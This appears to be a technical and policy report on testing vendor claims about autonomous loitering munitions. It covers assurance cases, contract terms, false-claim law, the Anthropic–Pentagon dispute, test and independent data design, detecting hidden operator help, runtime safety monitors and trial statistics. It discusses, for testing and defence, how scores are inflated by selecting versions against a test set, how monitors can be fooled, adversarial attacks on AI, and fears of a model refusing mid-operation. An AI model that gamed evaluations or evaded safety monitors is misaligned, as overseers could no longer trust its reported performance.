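| It then orders a climb, and no other part of the software overrides the order | A review of the code and 5,000 simulated dives | The review covered version 3.1, but the vendor will deliver version 3.3 |
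| The munition can pull out of the dive | 25 flights | It can't pull out if it loses the vehicle below 65 metres |

If all three smaller claims are true, the munition should abort. The table shows that the vendor still has to review the new version of the code and test the camera in smoke. Even 200 successes in a row are too few to establish a success rate of 99.9 per cent.

The 65-metre limit comes from the munition's speed. The munition descends at 50 metres a second, so it falls 25 metres in the half-second before the software detects that it has lost the vehicle, and it needs another 40 metres to pull out. If it loses the vehicle below 65 metres, it will hit the ground or something on it whatever the software does. The vendor has to state this limit in the claim, and the operator has to know about it.

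The table omits a more serious problem. Suppose the tank drives behind a barn and a tractor comes out on the other side. The software misidentifies the tractor as the tank, so it doesn't register the loss of the target or trigger a climb. The munition continues its dive and attacks a farmer, even though all the vendor's evidence is accurate.

Specialists call a reason like this a defeater, because it undermines the claim without contradicting the evidence. In its testing guidebook, the Department of Defense advises writers of assurance cases to document possible defeaters and either answer each one or reduce its effect. Here the vendor could add a fourth claim, that the software does not switch from the marked vehicle to another object. Testers could then drive a tank and a tractor behind a barn and see which one the munition follows.

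### Persuasive cases built on weak evidence

A company with good writers can produce a convincing assurance case from poor evidence. It can break a claim into 40 smaller ones and attach a document to each, and a busy official may then assume that somebody has checked them all.

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had finished a safety case for the Nimrod fleet the year before. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. The people who prepared it had assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe, and they treated the safety case as paperwork. A new drone has no such record, but a few impressive demonstrations could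 make its reviewers just as complacent.

Supporters of assurance cases reply that independent reviewers should look for evidence that defeats the claim, not just check that each box has a document in it. They are right, but independence alone is not enough, since the Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, the company QinetiQ. Reviewers also need the raw data, time to run their own tests and an explicit instruction to look for evidence that defeats the claim. A buyer could ask them to record every attempt to refute the argument, including those that failed.

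Kapusta and colleagues don't specify who these reviewers should be. Under their framework, developers establish the criteria for confidence and the review procedure, with guidance from their own organisation. The framework also sets no acceptable level of performance or risk. A buyer who adopted it unchanged could let the vendor propose both the standard and the reviewers, so the contract should specify both.

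Even so, there is good reason to put all the evidence into one case. As Kapusta and colleagues point out, a security team may look for familiar software weaknesses while a safety board checks that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable. Both may overlook an enemy who uses a specially designed pattern to fool the camera and make the robot move dangerously. When the evidence is in a single case, somebody has to ask who tested for that kind of attack.

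The work is expensive, and the Department of Defense concedes that it is hard to calculate how much confidence a finished case deserves. Buyers will probably find the case's list of gaps more useful than any overall score.

### Contract terms that make checking possible

Reviewers need access to the product and its history to look for defeaters (reasons to doubt the vendor's claims). A vendor has little reason to grant this access once it has won the order, so the buyer needs to require it in the contract.

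| Term | What it lets the buyer do | Position under US rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw logs of every flight | Count failed attempts and interventions | Left to negotiation |
| Records of model and software versions | Match each test result to the product delivered | Testers must work with the programme manager to seek access through the contract |
| Training data and its history | Look for misleading patterns and for overlap with test data | The programme manager must secure access for testers, so the contract has to provide it |
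| Connections for test instruments | Record what the software detected and decided as well as where the drone flew | The law requires open, modular designs; testers must seek the interface documents through the contract |
| Tests in unannounced conditions | Prevent the vendor from tuning the product to the test | Testers must withhold independent test data; other surprises in vendor trials depend on the contract |
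| Sharing results with other buyers | Spare allies from repeating the same tests | Left to negotiation |
| Payment after acceptance tests | Give the vendor a reason to fix faults | Standard purchasing terms let the government inspect and reject goods; the choice of test is left to negotiation |
| Notice of updates | Retest before a new version reaches soldiers | The programme manager must plan for retesting; the vendor's duty to give notice depends on the contract |

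Most of the duties in the last column come from the manual on operational testing, which binds Pentagon offices, not companies. The programme manager must make sure testers have the relevant datasets, the trained models and the legal rights to use them. If the contract doesn't mention training data, the programme manager has broken a rule, but the vendor may still refuse to hand it over.

The Department of Defense wrote the manual mainly for software that learns from labelled examples. It excluded generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, until test procedures for them mature. A buyer therefore cannot rely on the manual for access to the training history of a drone that learned to avoid obstacles through thousands of simulated crashes.

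The government's rights to technical data also depend on who paid for the development. Under US law, it generally gets broad rights if it paid and much narrower rights if the company did. Many drone makers develop their products with private money and sell them finished, so the government may own the drones without any right to see how the company made them. The data-rights rules developed around engineering drawings and computer code, and it is less clear how they apply to a trained model or the images used to train it. Companies also sell prototypes through agreements called other transactions, which are exempt from most federal purchasing rules and leave nearly all of these terms to negotiation. A buyer has the most bargaining power while several companies are still competing.

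Vendors have fair reasons to resist some of these terms. Training data can be a small company's most valuable asset, and every copy gives a rival or a foreign intelligence service another chance to steal it. The two sides can often compromise by letting testers examine the data and models on the company's own computers. The Pentagon's manual already lists the developer's computing environment among the things testers should seek access to.

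The Department of Defense recommends government-owned designs for test instruments, with built-in connections for recording the software's internal decisions. In the barn example, a camera on the ground would show the munition flying into a tractor. The internal record would show whether the software had mistaken the tractor for the tank or had recognised that it had lost the tank but failed to climb. These faults would need different fixes. The Department of Defense warns that open designs also have drawbacks, including the risk that an enemy learns more about how the system works.

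An acceptance test should check the claims in the claim table without revealing the exact trial conditions in advance. If the vendor claims that its munition works in winds of up to 12 metres a second, the contract can let testers choose any wind speed within that limit on the day. The buyer could pay part of the price on delivery and the rest after the munition passes. This gives the vendor a reason to argue for easy conditions, so both sides should agree the limits and scoring rules before signing.

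The right to share test results deserves more attention than it usually gets. Some commercial software licences forbid customers from publishing performance tests, and a defence vendor can ask for a similar restriction. An allied army considering the same drone would then have to find each fault itself. A contract can allow governments to exchange results in confidence, since there are good reasons to keep weaknesses from an enemy.

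### Remedies for false claims

If a product fails its acceptance test, the government can normally reject it or require the vendor to correct it. A warranty extends this protection beyond delivery by committing the vendor to repair or replace products that don't perform as promised. With a munition that destroys itself on its first real flight, the buyer will struggle to prove that a particular failure breached the warranty unless it has logs sent back by radio or a few spare munitions from the same batch to test.

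The government can also end the contract. If it terminates for default because the vendor failed to deliver what it promised, it can usually charge the vendor the extra cost of buying a replacement. If it terminates for convenience, it doesn't have to prove fault but normally pays for the work already done. Default is harder to prove when the autonomy claim is vague. If the contract promises only "level 4 autonomy", the vendor can point to whichever scale suits it. If the contract instead promises that the system will mark 85 per cent of armoured vehicles and it finds only half, the vendor has to explain the shortfall.

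The US False Claims Act applies when a company knowingly makes a false statement to obtain federal money and the statement matters to the decision to pay. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth as well as deliberate lying. The company can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. Whistleblowers can bring cases themselves and keep part of the money recovered. Their ability to sue is especially useful for autonomy claims, because the people who watched a system's failed flights probably work for the vendor.

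The Act does not punish honest mistakes. The maker of the vehicle that reacted to red instead of to stop signs would not be liable unless it had recklessly ignored evidence of the fault. A programme office could also weaken a later case if it discovers unreported interventions but keeps paying to protect its schedule. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that if the government pays in full despite knowing about a violation, this is strong evidence that the violation didn't matter to it.

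Whistleblowers have used the False Claims Act against technical claims by defence contractors. In 2022 the rocket maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million to settle allegations that it had misrepresented its compliance with cybersecurity requirements. It is unclear whether anyone has used the Act against a claim about military autonomy, partly because whistleblower cases start under seal and may stay secret for years.

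In April 2025 federal prosecutors in New York used ordinary fraud law to charge the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with deceiving investors by telling them that AI completed its customers' purchases. They alleged that almost none of the purchases were automated and that workers in the Philippines and elsewhere completed them by hand. A drone company that hid a remote pilot from the Pentagon would be making a similar false claim.

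### When the vendor claims less than the buyer wants

In its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic said that its model Claude was not good enough for use in fully autonomous weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the Pentagon awarded contracts of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. It later reportedly asked AI companies to allow their models to be used for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

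In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), gave reliability as a main reason for refusing to let the company's AI be used in fully autonomous weapons. He wrote that such weapons may prove critical for national defence, but that today's most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He also said that the weapons need oversight and safeguards that don't yet exist, and that the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer to work with it on improving reliability.

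The government's main public argument was about who should decide how the military uses the technology. In a statement quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Todd Blanche of the Justice Department said that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". Officials also argued that a supplier's restrictions could compromise military operations. This concern is reasonable because a commander who relies on a model for planning needs to know that it won't refuse a task halfway through an operation.

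A government may be entitled to decide which lawful weapons it builds, and Claude may still be too unreliable to control one. The contract language the Pentagon wanted would have settled who had permission to decide, but it would not have shown how often Claude picks the wrong target.

A vendor's warning about its own product is stronger evidence than its praise, particularly if the warning costs it business. But Anthropic also had ethical objections to some uses, and "not reliable enough" is about as hard to test as "fully autonomous" unless someone names a function, conditions and a success rate. Claude might fail at choosing targets in a crowded city but be good enough at recognising warships in open water. Anthropic and the Pentagon had no ready-made procedure for finding out, because the Pentagon's manual excludes generative AI. The Congressional Research Service noted in April that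 the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using Claude or any similar model inside an autonomous weapon.

In response, the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, cancelled its contracts, began removing Claude from its systems and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The June presidential memorandum that ordered a review of the autonomous weapons directive also called for contract clauses to stop companies from disabling or materially changing national security AI, as Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) explains.

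Anthropic challenged the designation under two laws, with opposite results. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one version as unlawful retaliation for the company's views on AI safety. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority found the Pentagon's decision reasonable and took seriously the danger that an overly restricted model might shut down during an operation. The court ruled on the limits of the defence secretary's authority, not on whether Claude could safely control a weapon. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending in late November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court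 would probably agree.

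## Measuring what the system does without its operator

Government testers have to measure how often a weapon works without help, because neither a contract nor a court can establish it. They have to run the weapon themselves, in conditions they choose, and count everything people do for it during the test.

### A trial from start to finish

Suppose an army has bought 60 of the loitering munitions from the earlier example, fitted with dummy warheads. Its testers first use the claim table to choose which functions to test. They reserve most of the flights for finding a vehicle, tracking it and hitting it, because the vendor's evidence for these functions is weakest.

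Before the first launch, testers write down when a mission starts, what counts as success and which operator actions the claim permits. In experiments, by contrast, the Department of Defense allows success criteria to change along the way, because the purpose is to discover what a new technology might do. A vendor can learn a lot from an experiment, but a buyer shouldn't accept the results as proof of a claim.

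The testers then choose the operating conditions. Six conditions (light, weather, ground cover, vehicle type, vehicle speed and jamming) with three settings each give 729 combinations, far more than the number of munitions the army has. The Department of Defense's manual on operational testing lists combinatorial testing as a way to cover the interactions between conditions systematically. Fewer than 20 well-chosen flights can include every pair of settings at least once. If the munition always fails when drizzle coincides with hedgerows, the testers will see it fail. They may still miss a fault that needs three conditions at once, and one flight per pair is far too few to establish a success rate.

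Testing starts indoors with the AI model, the trained software that turns camera pictures into detections. Testers feed it thousands of stored infrared pictures and count its errors, at almost no cost per picture. The munition may contain several models, perhaps one that spots vehicles and another that follows a marked vehicle from frame to frame. The manual tells testers to consider each model and the combined result. A tracking model may work perfectly when testers start it on the centre of a tank, but badly when the spotting model starts it on the edge of a hot exhaust plume.

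CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warns that technical measures of a component, or even of a whole system, may not match performance in operations. After the indoor tests, the testers therefore install the model on the munition's own computer and connect it to the real camera and flight controls. Each munition destroys itself, so they can first mount this equipment under a reusable drone and repeat the same search 50 times. The Department of Defense calls such a stand-in a surrogate platform and suggests working up from simulations and cheap drones to complex aircraft such as the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter. A slow drone doesn't shake the camera the way a dive at 50 metres a second does, so the testers still have to fly the munition.

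In the last stage, ordinary soldiers use the munition against other soldiers who are trying to defeat it. On the first day, the opposing side parks its vehicles the way its own manuals prescribe. Each evening it studies what the munition found and changes its methods, for example by draping wet netting over hot engines, setting out heated decoys, parking a tank against a barn or jamming the radio link during the 20 seconds in which the operator can veto an attack. The testers should report results day by day, because an average would hide a fall in the success rate from, say, 80 per cent on Monday to 30 per cent on Friday. Even a clever opposing team may behave differently from the real enemy, and testers can't reproduce every threat on a range.

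### Data that the developer never sees

The Department of Defense's manual divides the data for an AI model into four sets.

| Dataset | Purpose | Relation to the other sets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | Developers teach the model with it; nobody may use it to judge operational performance | May contain real or artificial data |
| Validation | Developers check how well the model is learning and adjust its settings | Comes from the same population as the training data |
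| Test | Developers and testers both measure the finished model, so that they judge it consistently | May come from the same population |
| Independent test | Testers measure how the model copes with realistic military conditions | Has no instance in common with the others; developers never see it |

Developers can spoil a test set without training on it. Suppose a company builds 20 versions of its recognition software, each of which gets 80 per cent of pictures right in the long run, and tests them all on the same 400 pictures. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the best will probably score about 84 per cent by luck. The company keeps that version and reports 84 per cent, but the version's accuracy on new pictures falls back to 80 per cent.

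Even if the pictures stay secret, reporting a score on the independent data after every update lets the vendor keep whichever version scored best, which inflates the result in the same way. Testers should therefore report scores rarely and replace any pictures they have discussed with the vendor. The manual provides for the independent set to grow over time. It also requires the programme manager to set up a "trusted agent" with the test organisations to help develop and maintain the test data.

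The independent set should contain familiar examples, unfamiliar examples and faulty inputs. For the munition, the last two could be a tank type absent from the training data and a picture with half its pixels missing. The rule against sharing instances between the training and test sets still allows near-identical pictures, so testers also need to keep all pictures of the same vehicle, place or day in one set. Because the test set is secret, honest vendors can't check its labels. If a tester has labelled a tractor as a tank, the software's correct answer is marked wrong, so someone other than the vendor should review disputed labels.

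The manual apparently still excluded reinforcement learning and generative AI in July 2026. That month, the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) still listed the original version of 9 December 2024, with no changes, in its *DoW Manuals & Publications*. In March, according to GAO, officials were planning to revise weapon-testing policies more generally.

Testers can still count the successful missions of a system that the manual excludes, but they lack an agreed equivalent of the unseen pictures. For a drone that learned to dodge obstacles in a simulator, that equivalent might be landscapes that the developers never loaded. For a generative model that writes search plans, several plans may be good, so testers need experts or written rules to judge each one. They also have to repeat each request, because the model may write a good plan the first time and a bad one the next.

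Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, described an October GAO review in which officials said that Pentagon AI projects don't always follow the department's AI guidelines closely. The projects GAO surveyed included weapons for recognising targets and for countering camouflage.

### Finding hidden human help

Hidden help can be as small as nudging the camera with a joystick, correcting a mark on the screen or typing in coordinates before launch. An engineer who has worked on a prototype through 200 flights may correct it out of habit, without meaning to cheat.

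Testers should record every command at the point where the munition receives it, because a log kept at the operator's console misses commands from anywhere else. They can also place their own radio receivers around the range to look for transmissions that don't match the log, such as those from an onboard phone modem that would let someone in another city steer the munition. The clocks have to agree, since a two-second error could make an operator's correction appear to come after the munition had already recovered.

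Cutting or jamming the control link is a more direct check. If the success rate falls from 90 per cent with the link to 40 per cent without it, the operators were probably contributing a lot, whatever the log shows. But if the link drops during the veto period, the mission might have failed only because this munition cancelled its attack, as the contractor said it would.

The testers can cut the link during the flight out and the search, then restore it for the attack. For the attack, they can install a filter between the control station and the radio that passes only the permitted commands (launch, reject a target and stop). If the operator tries to put a mark back on a tank, the filter blocks the command. To build the filter, testers need the vendor's message formats.

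Soldiers with the normal training should run the missions, while the vendor's engineers sit away from the controls with no way to talk to the crew. Engineers can also help between flights by adjusting settings to suit the test course. Testers can detect this by comparing checksums, short codes calculated from the software and settings files, before each launch. Range staff should position the vehicles after the crew has drawn the search area and keep the positions from the vendor, because a munition that carries a tank's coordinates does not need to search for it. If a connector breaks, testers can let an engineer repair it between missions and record what the engineer did.

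### When 90 per cent means 35 per cent

Suppose the testers fly 20 missions, each with one armoured vehicle in the search area. The munition hits the vehicle in 18 of them, and the vendor announces a success rate of 90 per cent. But in 11 of those 18 missions, the mark slipped off the vehicle before the dive and the operator tapped the screen to put it back. Under the claim, the operator may reject a target but not re-mark one, so these taps are interventions. The munition succeeded unaided in seven missions out of 20, or 35 per cent.

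The testers score each function separately.

| Function | Attempts | Succeeded unaided | Succeeded with an intervention | Failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fly to the search area and stay inside it | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Find and mark the vehicle | 20 | 19 | 0 | 1 |
| Keep the mark on the vehicle until the dive | 19 | 8 | 11 | 0 |
| Hit the marked vehicle | 19 | 18 | 0 | 1 |

The only miss was among the eight missions in which the mark held, which leaves seven unaided hits in 20 missions, or 35 per cent. The table shows that the vendor should work on tracking, since the munition finds vehicles and steers into them well. The figures in the original claim implied that about 73 per cent of launches would end in a hit with no help beyond the veto. The measured rate is less than half of that, although 20 missions leave a wide margin of error.

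An army that assigns one attentive soldier to each munition might be content with a 90 per cent success rate. But a soldier supervising six munitions at once can't watch all six marks, so the success rate will probably fall towards 35 per cent.

The vendor could fairly object that 35 per cent is too low. Some operators may have tapped too early, when the munition would have found the vehicle again without help. Counting every helped mission as a failure gives 35 per cent, and counting every one as a success gives 90. If none of the taps did any harm, the munition alone would have scored between the two. To narrow the range, testers can fly more missions and use the filter that blocks re-marking on a randomly chosen half. They can also replay the recorded video through the tracking software on the ground, but a replay can't show how the munition's movements would have changed the picture.

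A count of interventions alone can also mislead, because one joystick correction may last a minute while three taps take a second each. For each intervention, testers should record the function involved, how long the intervention lasted, the reason for it, and whether the munition signalled for help or the operator noticed the problem. A munition that signals for help is much easier to supervise than one that drifts off target without warning.

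California required companies testing self-driving cars on public roads to report each year how often a safety driver took over or the software disengaged. The figures were hard to compare because companies drove on different streets and used their own judgement about which events to report. A low figure could reflect better software, easier roads or a safety driver less inclined to take over.

### Recording what the system perceived and decided

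The intervention log shows that the mark slipped 11 times, but not why. To find the cause, testers need what the Department of Defense calls cognitive instrumentation, which records what the sensors supplied, how the software interpreted it and which action it selected. The record might show that the camera picture froze for half a second, that the tracking model scored a hedge higher than the tank, or that the model tracked the tank correctly and a coding error moved the mark.

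Testers may not be able to tell from internal records why a neural network chose the hedge, because its calculations produce millions of numbers. The Department of Defense accepts that they may need other tools to interpret AI components. Recording also uses computing power, which may slow the munition's responses, so testers can repeat some flights with the recorder off. Because the vendor's code often writes the log, testers should check it against footage from cameras on the ground.

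The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), a bill Senator Schiff introduced in June, would require similar records from weapons in service. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to recommend or engage targets. These weapons would have to record target selection data, decision logic and operator actions in enough detail for someone to review an engagement afterwards.

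### Looking for failures on purpose

Typical missions mostly reveal typical failures. The Department of Defense recommends several ways to find the others.

Boundary search uses a simulation to find where performance changes sharply. A program runs thousands of virtual missions, varying the light, the range and how much of the target vehicle a hedge hides. It might find that the munition marks 90 per cent of tanks that are 60 per cent visible but only 30 per cent of those that are half visible. Testers then concentrate their real flights near that boundary. This matters here because the vendor's claim covers vehicles that are "at least half visible". If the simulated hedges are too thin, the program will put the boundary in the wrong place.

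In adversarial testing, a team or another AI program plays the enemy and tries to make the system fail. For the munition, the team might paint patterns on a truck until the software marks it as a tank, or find out how little netting hides a real tank. The Department of Defense's manual requires live-fire testing to cover attacks on the AI itself, including poisoned data, inputs that deceive the model, and attempts to extract information from it. A team may find no weakness because it lacked time, imagination or knowledge of the enemy's equipment, so the testers should report how long it tried and what it was allowed to use.

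Failure-path testing starts with a fault and follows its consequences. Testers might make the camera send the same picture repeatedly. The software could then calculate that a moving tank has stopped and steer the munition towards an empty stretch of road. Testers can also fill the computer's memory, disconnect a sensor or send random, malformed commands, a technique called fuzz testing. In each case they check whether the munition reports the fault and fails in the way the claim table specifies. Once they have automated these tests, they can repeat them after every software change. But a complex system has too many possible sequences of faults to list, and some faults show up only after hours of vibration or heat.

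### Certifying tasks and comparing the system with people

The Department of Defense suggests certifying autonomous systems for one task at a time and adding tasks as they improve, much as an army certifies a new driver for some vehicles and roads before others. The army could certify the munition for finding stationary vehicles on open ground by day, but withhold certification for hedgerows until the vendor fixes the tracking. Soldiers would get a useful weapon sooner and know where not to use it.

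People's skills usually carry over to similar tasks, so an examiner who sees a recruit drive well in heavy rain can assume that the recruit will cope with drizzle. But a machine-learning model may fail on a change that a person would hardly notice, so each of its certificates must cover narrower conditions than a person's would. Success rates also multiply across a mission, so a system that passes each task separately may still fail too many whole missions. For tasks that involve complex decisions, examiners may disagree about what counts as good performance.

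A programme office can use human performance as the pass mark if it has no better one. Testers could show trained soldiers the same infrared video that the munition receives, with the same time limit, and count the vehicles they find and the tractors they mistake for tanks. The Department of Defense cautions that suitable human standards don't always exist and that some depend on expert judgement.

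Soldiers and software can have the same average error rate but differ in how often many of them make the same mistake at once. Suppose both mistake 2 per cent of tractors for tanks. Fifty soldiers looking at the same unusual tractor will probably disagree about it, and some will speak up, whereas fifty munitions running the same software may all mistake it for a tank. Testers should therefore compare errors case by case as well as in total.

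### Testing the operator and the machine together

When a weapon has a human supervisor, the supervisor's performance is part of the test result. The Department of Defense varies the test with the human's role. If a person must approve each action, testers focus on whether the display gives that person enough information to make a sound decision. If a person only supervises, they check whether the system detects anomalies and raises an alert, and whether the person responds in time. If nobody supervises, they check whether the system acts reliably within the limits of what its commander intended.

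The Department of Defense's manual also requires testers to find out whether users can predict what the system will do, interpret its decisions, and recognise unexpected behaviour soon enough to react. Testers also consider usability, training and instructions, and may take physiological measurements of operators. The department's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) calls for work on human-machine teaming and "calibrated trust" during development, because problems found late lead to costly redesign. Trust is well calibrated if operators rely on the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, so an operator who prevents mistaken attacks by rejecting every target, including valid ones, trusts the system too little.

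If the munition marks the wrong object in 1 per cent of searches, as the contractor's claim allows, it will mark about ten wrong objects in 1,000 searches. If operators reject nine of the ten, the munition will attack one, and if they reject half, it will attack five. Testers can measure the rejection rate by inserting false marks into an operator's display and counting how many the operator rejects within 20 seconds. They should repeat the test with tired operators and with operators supervising several munitions.

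The number of false marks in a trial affects how reliably the operator catches them. In a 2005 laboratory experiment modelled on baggage screening, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. A soldier who sees a false mark every few minutes during a trial will stay alert, but one who has approved 200 correct marks in a row may approve the next without looking. A trial in which false marks are as rare as in real use takes far longer and produces only a few errors to count, so testers may also need to run one with frequent false marks.

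### Testing the safety claims

Testers should score safety separately from mission success. A munition that flies outside its permitted area and then destroys a tank meets the contractor's claim about mission success but not the one about safety.

A team can do much of the work before any flight. In system-theoretic process analysis, which the Department of Defense recommends, the team lists the losses it wants to prevent and maps which people and programs control what. For every command, it asks what could go wrong if the command is not sent, if it is sent at all, if it comes too early, too late or out of order, and if it lasts too long or stops too soon. The team then works out what could cause each dangerous case.

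The Department of Defense describes one use of the method on an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. After the aircraft had gone through the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes, the team found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the flight-test procedures. Some handovers between human and software were ambiguous, and the manoeuvre for safely returning control to a human was possibly unsafe itself. The results depend heavily on the team's skill, and the method doesn't directly produce probabilities.

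To test the stop command, testers can connect the munition's real radio and computer on a bench and cheaply send thousands of commands with weak signals and a heavily loaded processor. They then send some in flight, during every phase of the mission. Under the claim, the munition has one second to respond, and in a dive it falls 50 metres in that time. It needs another 40 metres to pull out, so a command that arrives below 90 metres may come too late even if the software responds within the claimed second.

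A radio link can fail partially, so testers should delay messages, corrupt some of them and block one direction at a time, as well as cutting the link completely. If the munition can send pictures but not receive commands, an operator may see a normal display and believe that the veto still works. The U.S. Senate bill would forbid autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms, once communications degrade or fail, from selecting and engaging any target that an authorised operator had not already selected. A tester could check this by cutting the link before anyone has chosen a target and then driving a tank past.

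To measure how often the munition picks wrong targets, testers need search areas that contain civilian vehicles and no valid target. If every trial includes a tank, the munition may find it within two minutes and never examine the tractor in the next field. Without a valid target, it has to search for the full 20 minutes and has far more chances to make a mistake. The trials will still leave out some objects found in a real village, because testers can only include those they have thought of.

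### A simpler program that takes over

Engineers can add protection with runtime assurance, in which a separate, much simpler program monitors the system and takes control when it approaches a safety limit. The main program may contain a neural network that nobody can check completely, but the monitor follows fixed rules. If the monitor is small enough, engineers can use formal verification to prove mathematically that it meets its specification. The Department of Defense recommends runtime assurance for trials because testers can try riskier manoeuvres when a reliable program is ready to recover the aircraft.

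The monitor for a geographic limit has to act before the munition reaches the boundary. Suppose the munition flies towards the boundary at an airspeed of 30 metres a second, with a tailwind of 12 metres a second. It covers 21 metres in the half-second the monitor takes to react. In a turn with a 45-degree bank, it travels about 157 metres further before it starts to move away from the boundary. The monitor must therefore take control at least 180 metres before the boundary. If jamming of satellite navigation leaves the position uncertain by 300 metres, that distance grows to about 480 metres.

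A monitor that uses the same position estimate as the main program will share any error in it. Testers should give the munition false navigation signals and check whether the monitor detects them. They should also try to make the monitor take over when nothing is wrong, because false alarms will ruin missions and tempt soldiers to switch it off. The Department of Defense warns that engineers may struggle to define the safe limits when several limits interact, and that the monitor uses computing power and needs its own testing.

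The testers have to log every time the monitor takes over. If the monitor turns the munition back from the boundary, the geographic limit has held, but the main program has failed to keep the munition inside by itself. The buyer also needs to know whether the monitor is part of the product. If the vendor installed it only for the trial, the munitions soldiers receive won't have that protection.

A simple monitor can enforce fixed limits on position, speed and height, keep the munition inside its search area, and make it break off when the link drops. Target identity is hard to express as a fixed limit, so the monitor can't tell when a vehicle marked as a tank is actually a tractor. To do that, it would need a recognition model as hard to check as the one it supervises.

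## How many trials a claim needs

In the invented trial, the munition hit its target unaided in seven of 20 missions, or 35 per cent. If the testers repeated the trial in the same conditions, they might count five hits or ten, because luck has a large effect over so few missions. The true success rate, which the munition would show over thousands of missions, may be well above or below 35 per cent. The testers can't find it exactly, but they can calculate which rates are compatible with their results.

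A buyer usually cares most about the bottom of that range, called the lower confidence bound. This is the lowest success rate still compatible with the results at a chosen confidence level, here 95 per cent. If a vendor claims a 90 per cent success rate, a trial supports the claim if the lower bound is at least 90 per cent.

### Successes without a failure

The calculation is simplest when every trial succeeds. If the true success rate is p and the result of one trial doesn't affect the next, the chance of n successes in a row is pⁿ. For example, a munition that hits half the time has about a 6 per cent chance of hitting four times in a row.

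To support a claim of p, testers need a run of successes that a munition with a true rate of p or less would rarely achieve. At 95 per cent confidence, "rarely" means no more than 5 per cent of the time:

pⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(p)

For a claim of 90 per cent, ln(0.05) is −2.996 and ln(0.90) is −0.105. Dividing the first by the second gives 28.4, so the testers need 29 successes. The same formula applies to every row of the munition's claim table.

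| Claim | Claimed rate | Trials needed, all successful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find and mark a vehicle | 85% | 19 searches |
| Hit the marked vehicle | 90% | 29 attacks |
| Fly to the search area and stay inside it | 95% | 59 launches |
| Mark nothing else | 99% | 299 searches |
| Stop on command | 99.9% | 2,995 commands |

The documentation for reliability, a software package for engineers, includes a worked example of the 99.9 per cent case that also gives 2,995 trials. For high success rates, the number of trials needed is about three divided by the permitted failure rate, so a vendor who promises a tenth as many failures needs about ten times as many trials to prove it.

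The army in the example has 60 munitions. It would need about 36 launches to get 29 attacks, because some munitions won't reach the area or find a vehicle. It can't fly 299 searches with the munition itself, so it has to fly most of them with the reusable drone that carries the same equipment, and send the stop commands through the radio on the bench.

A reader can also use the formula in reverse to judge a published result. After n successes and no failures, the lower confidence bound on the success rate is 0.05 to the power 1/n. Ten successes in ten trials therefore support a rate of at least 74 per cent, while four in four support a rate of at least only 47 per cent.

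The same arithmetic applies to misses. DroneXL (2025), citing the Financial Times, reported that the Virtus, an attack drone made by the German company Stark, missed on all four attempts in trials with British and German forces. Four misses out of four rule out success rates above about 53 per cent. A drone with a true hit rate of 90 per cent would miss all four times in only one of 10,000 sets of four attempts, while one that hits half the time would do so in about one of 16.

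When a trial contains both hits and misses, testers add up the chances of every result at least as good as the one they saw. Seven hits in 20 give a lower confidence bound of 18 per cent and an upper bound of 56 per cent. The vendor's figures implied a rate of about 73 per cent, which is above the upper bound, so 20 missions are enough to reject the claim even though the true rate remains very uncertain. With the operator's help, the munition succeeded 18 times, an observed rate of 90 per cent, which supports a true rate of at least 72 per cent.

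A confidence of 95 per cent means that a munition with a true rate of 90 per cent or less would pass the 29-flight test no more than 5 per cent of the time. It doesn't mean that the claim has a 95 per cent chance of being true. The risk of a false pass grows if the vendor can repeat the test. A munition with a true rate of exactly 90 per cent has a 21 per cent chance of passing at least one of five such tests. If 20 vendors each enter a munition with that rate in a competition, the chance that at least one passes is 62 per cent.

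### The risk to an honest vendor

The 29-flight test protects the buyer but is harsh on vendors. A munition with a true success rate of 95 per cent exceeds a 90 per cent claim, yet it has only a 23 per cent chance of completing 29 flights without a failure. Statisticians call the chance of accepting a bad product the buyer's risk, and the chance of rejecting a good one the vendor's risk.

Testers can reduce the vendor's risk by allowing some failures, but they then need more flights to keep the buyer's risk at 5 per cent.

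| Failures allowed | Flights | Chance of passing if true rate is 90% | If 95% | If 98% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 29 | 5% | 23% | 56% |
| 1 | 46 | 5% | 32% | 77% |
| 2 | 61 | 5% | 41% | 88% |
| 11 | 180 | 5% | 81% | Over 99% |

A product that only just meets its claim will nearly always fail, whichever test the buyer chooses. The contract should therefore name two success rates, one the buyer must be able to rely on and a higher one the vendor designs for. If the two rates are close, telling them apart takes hundreds of flights.

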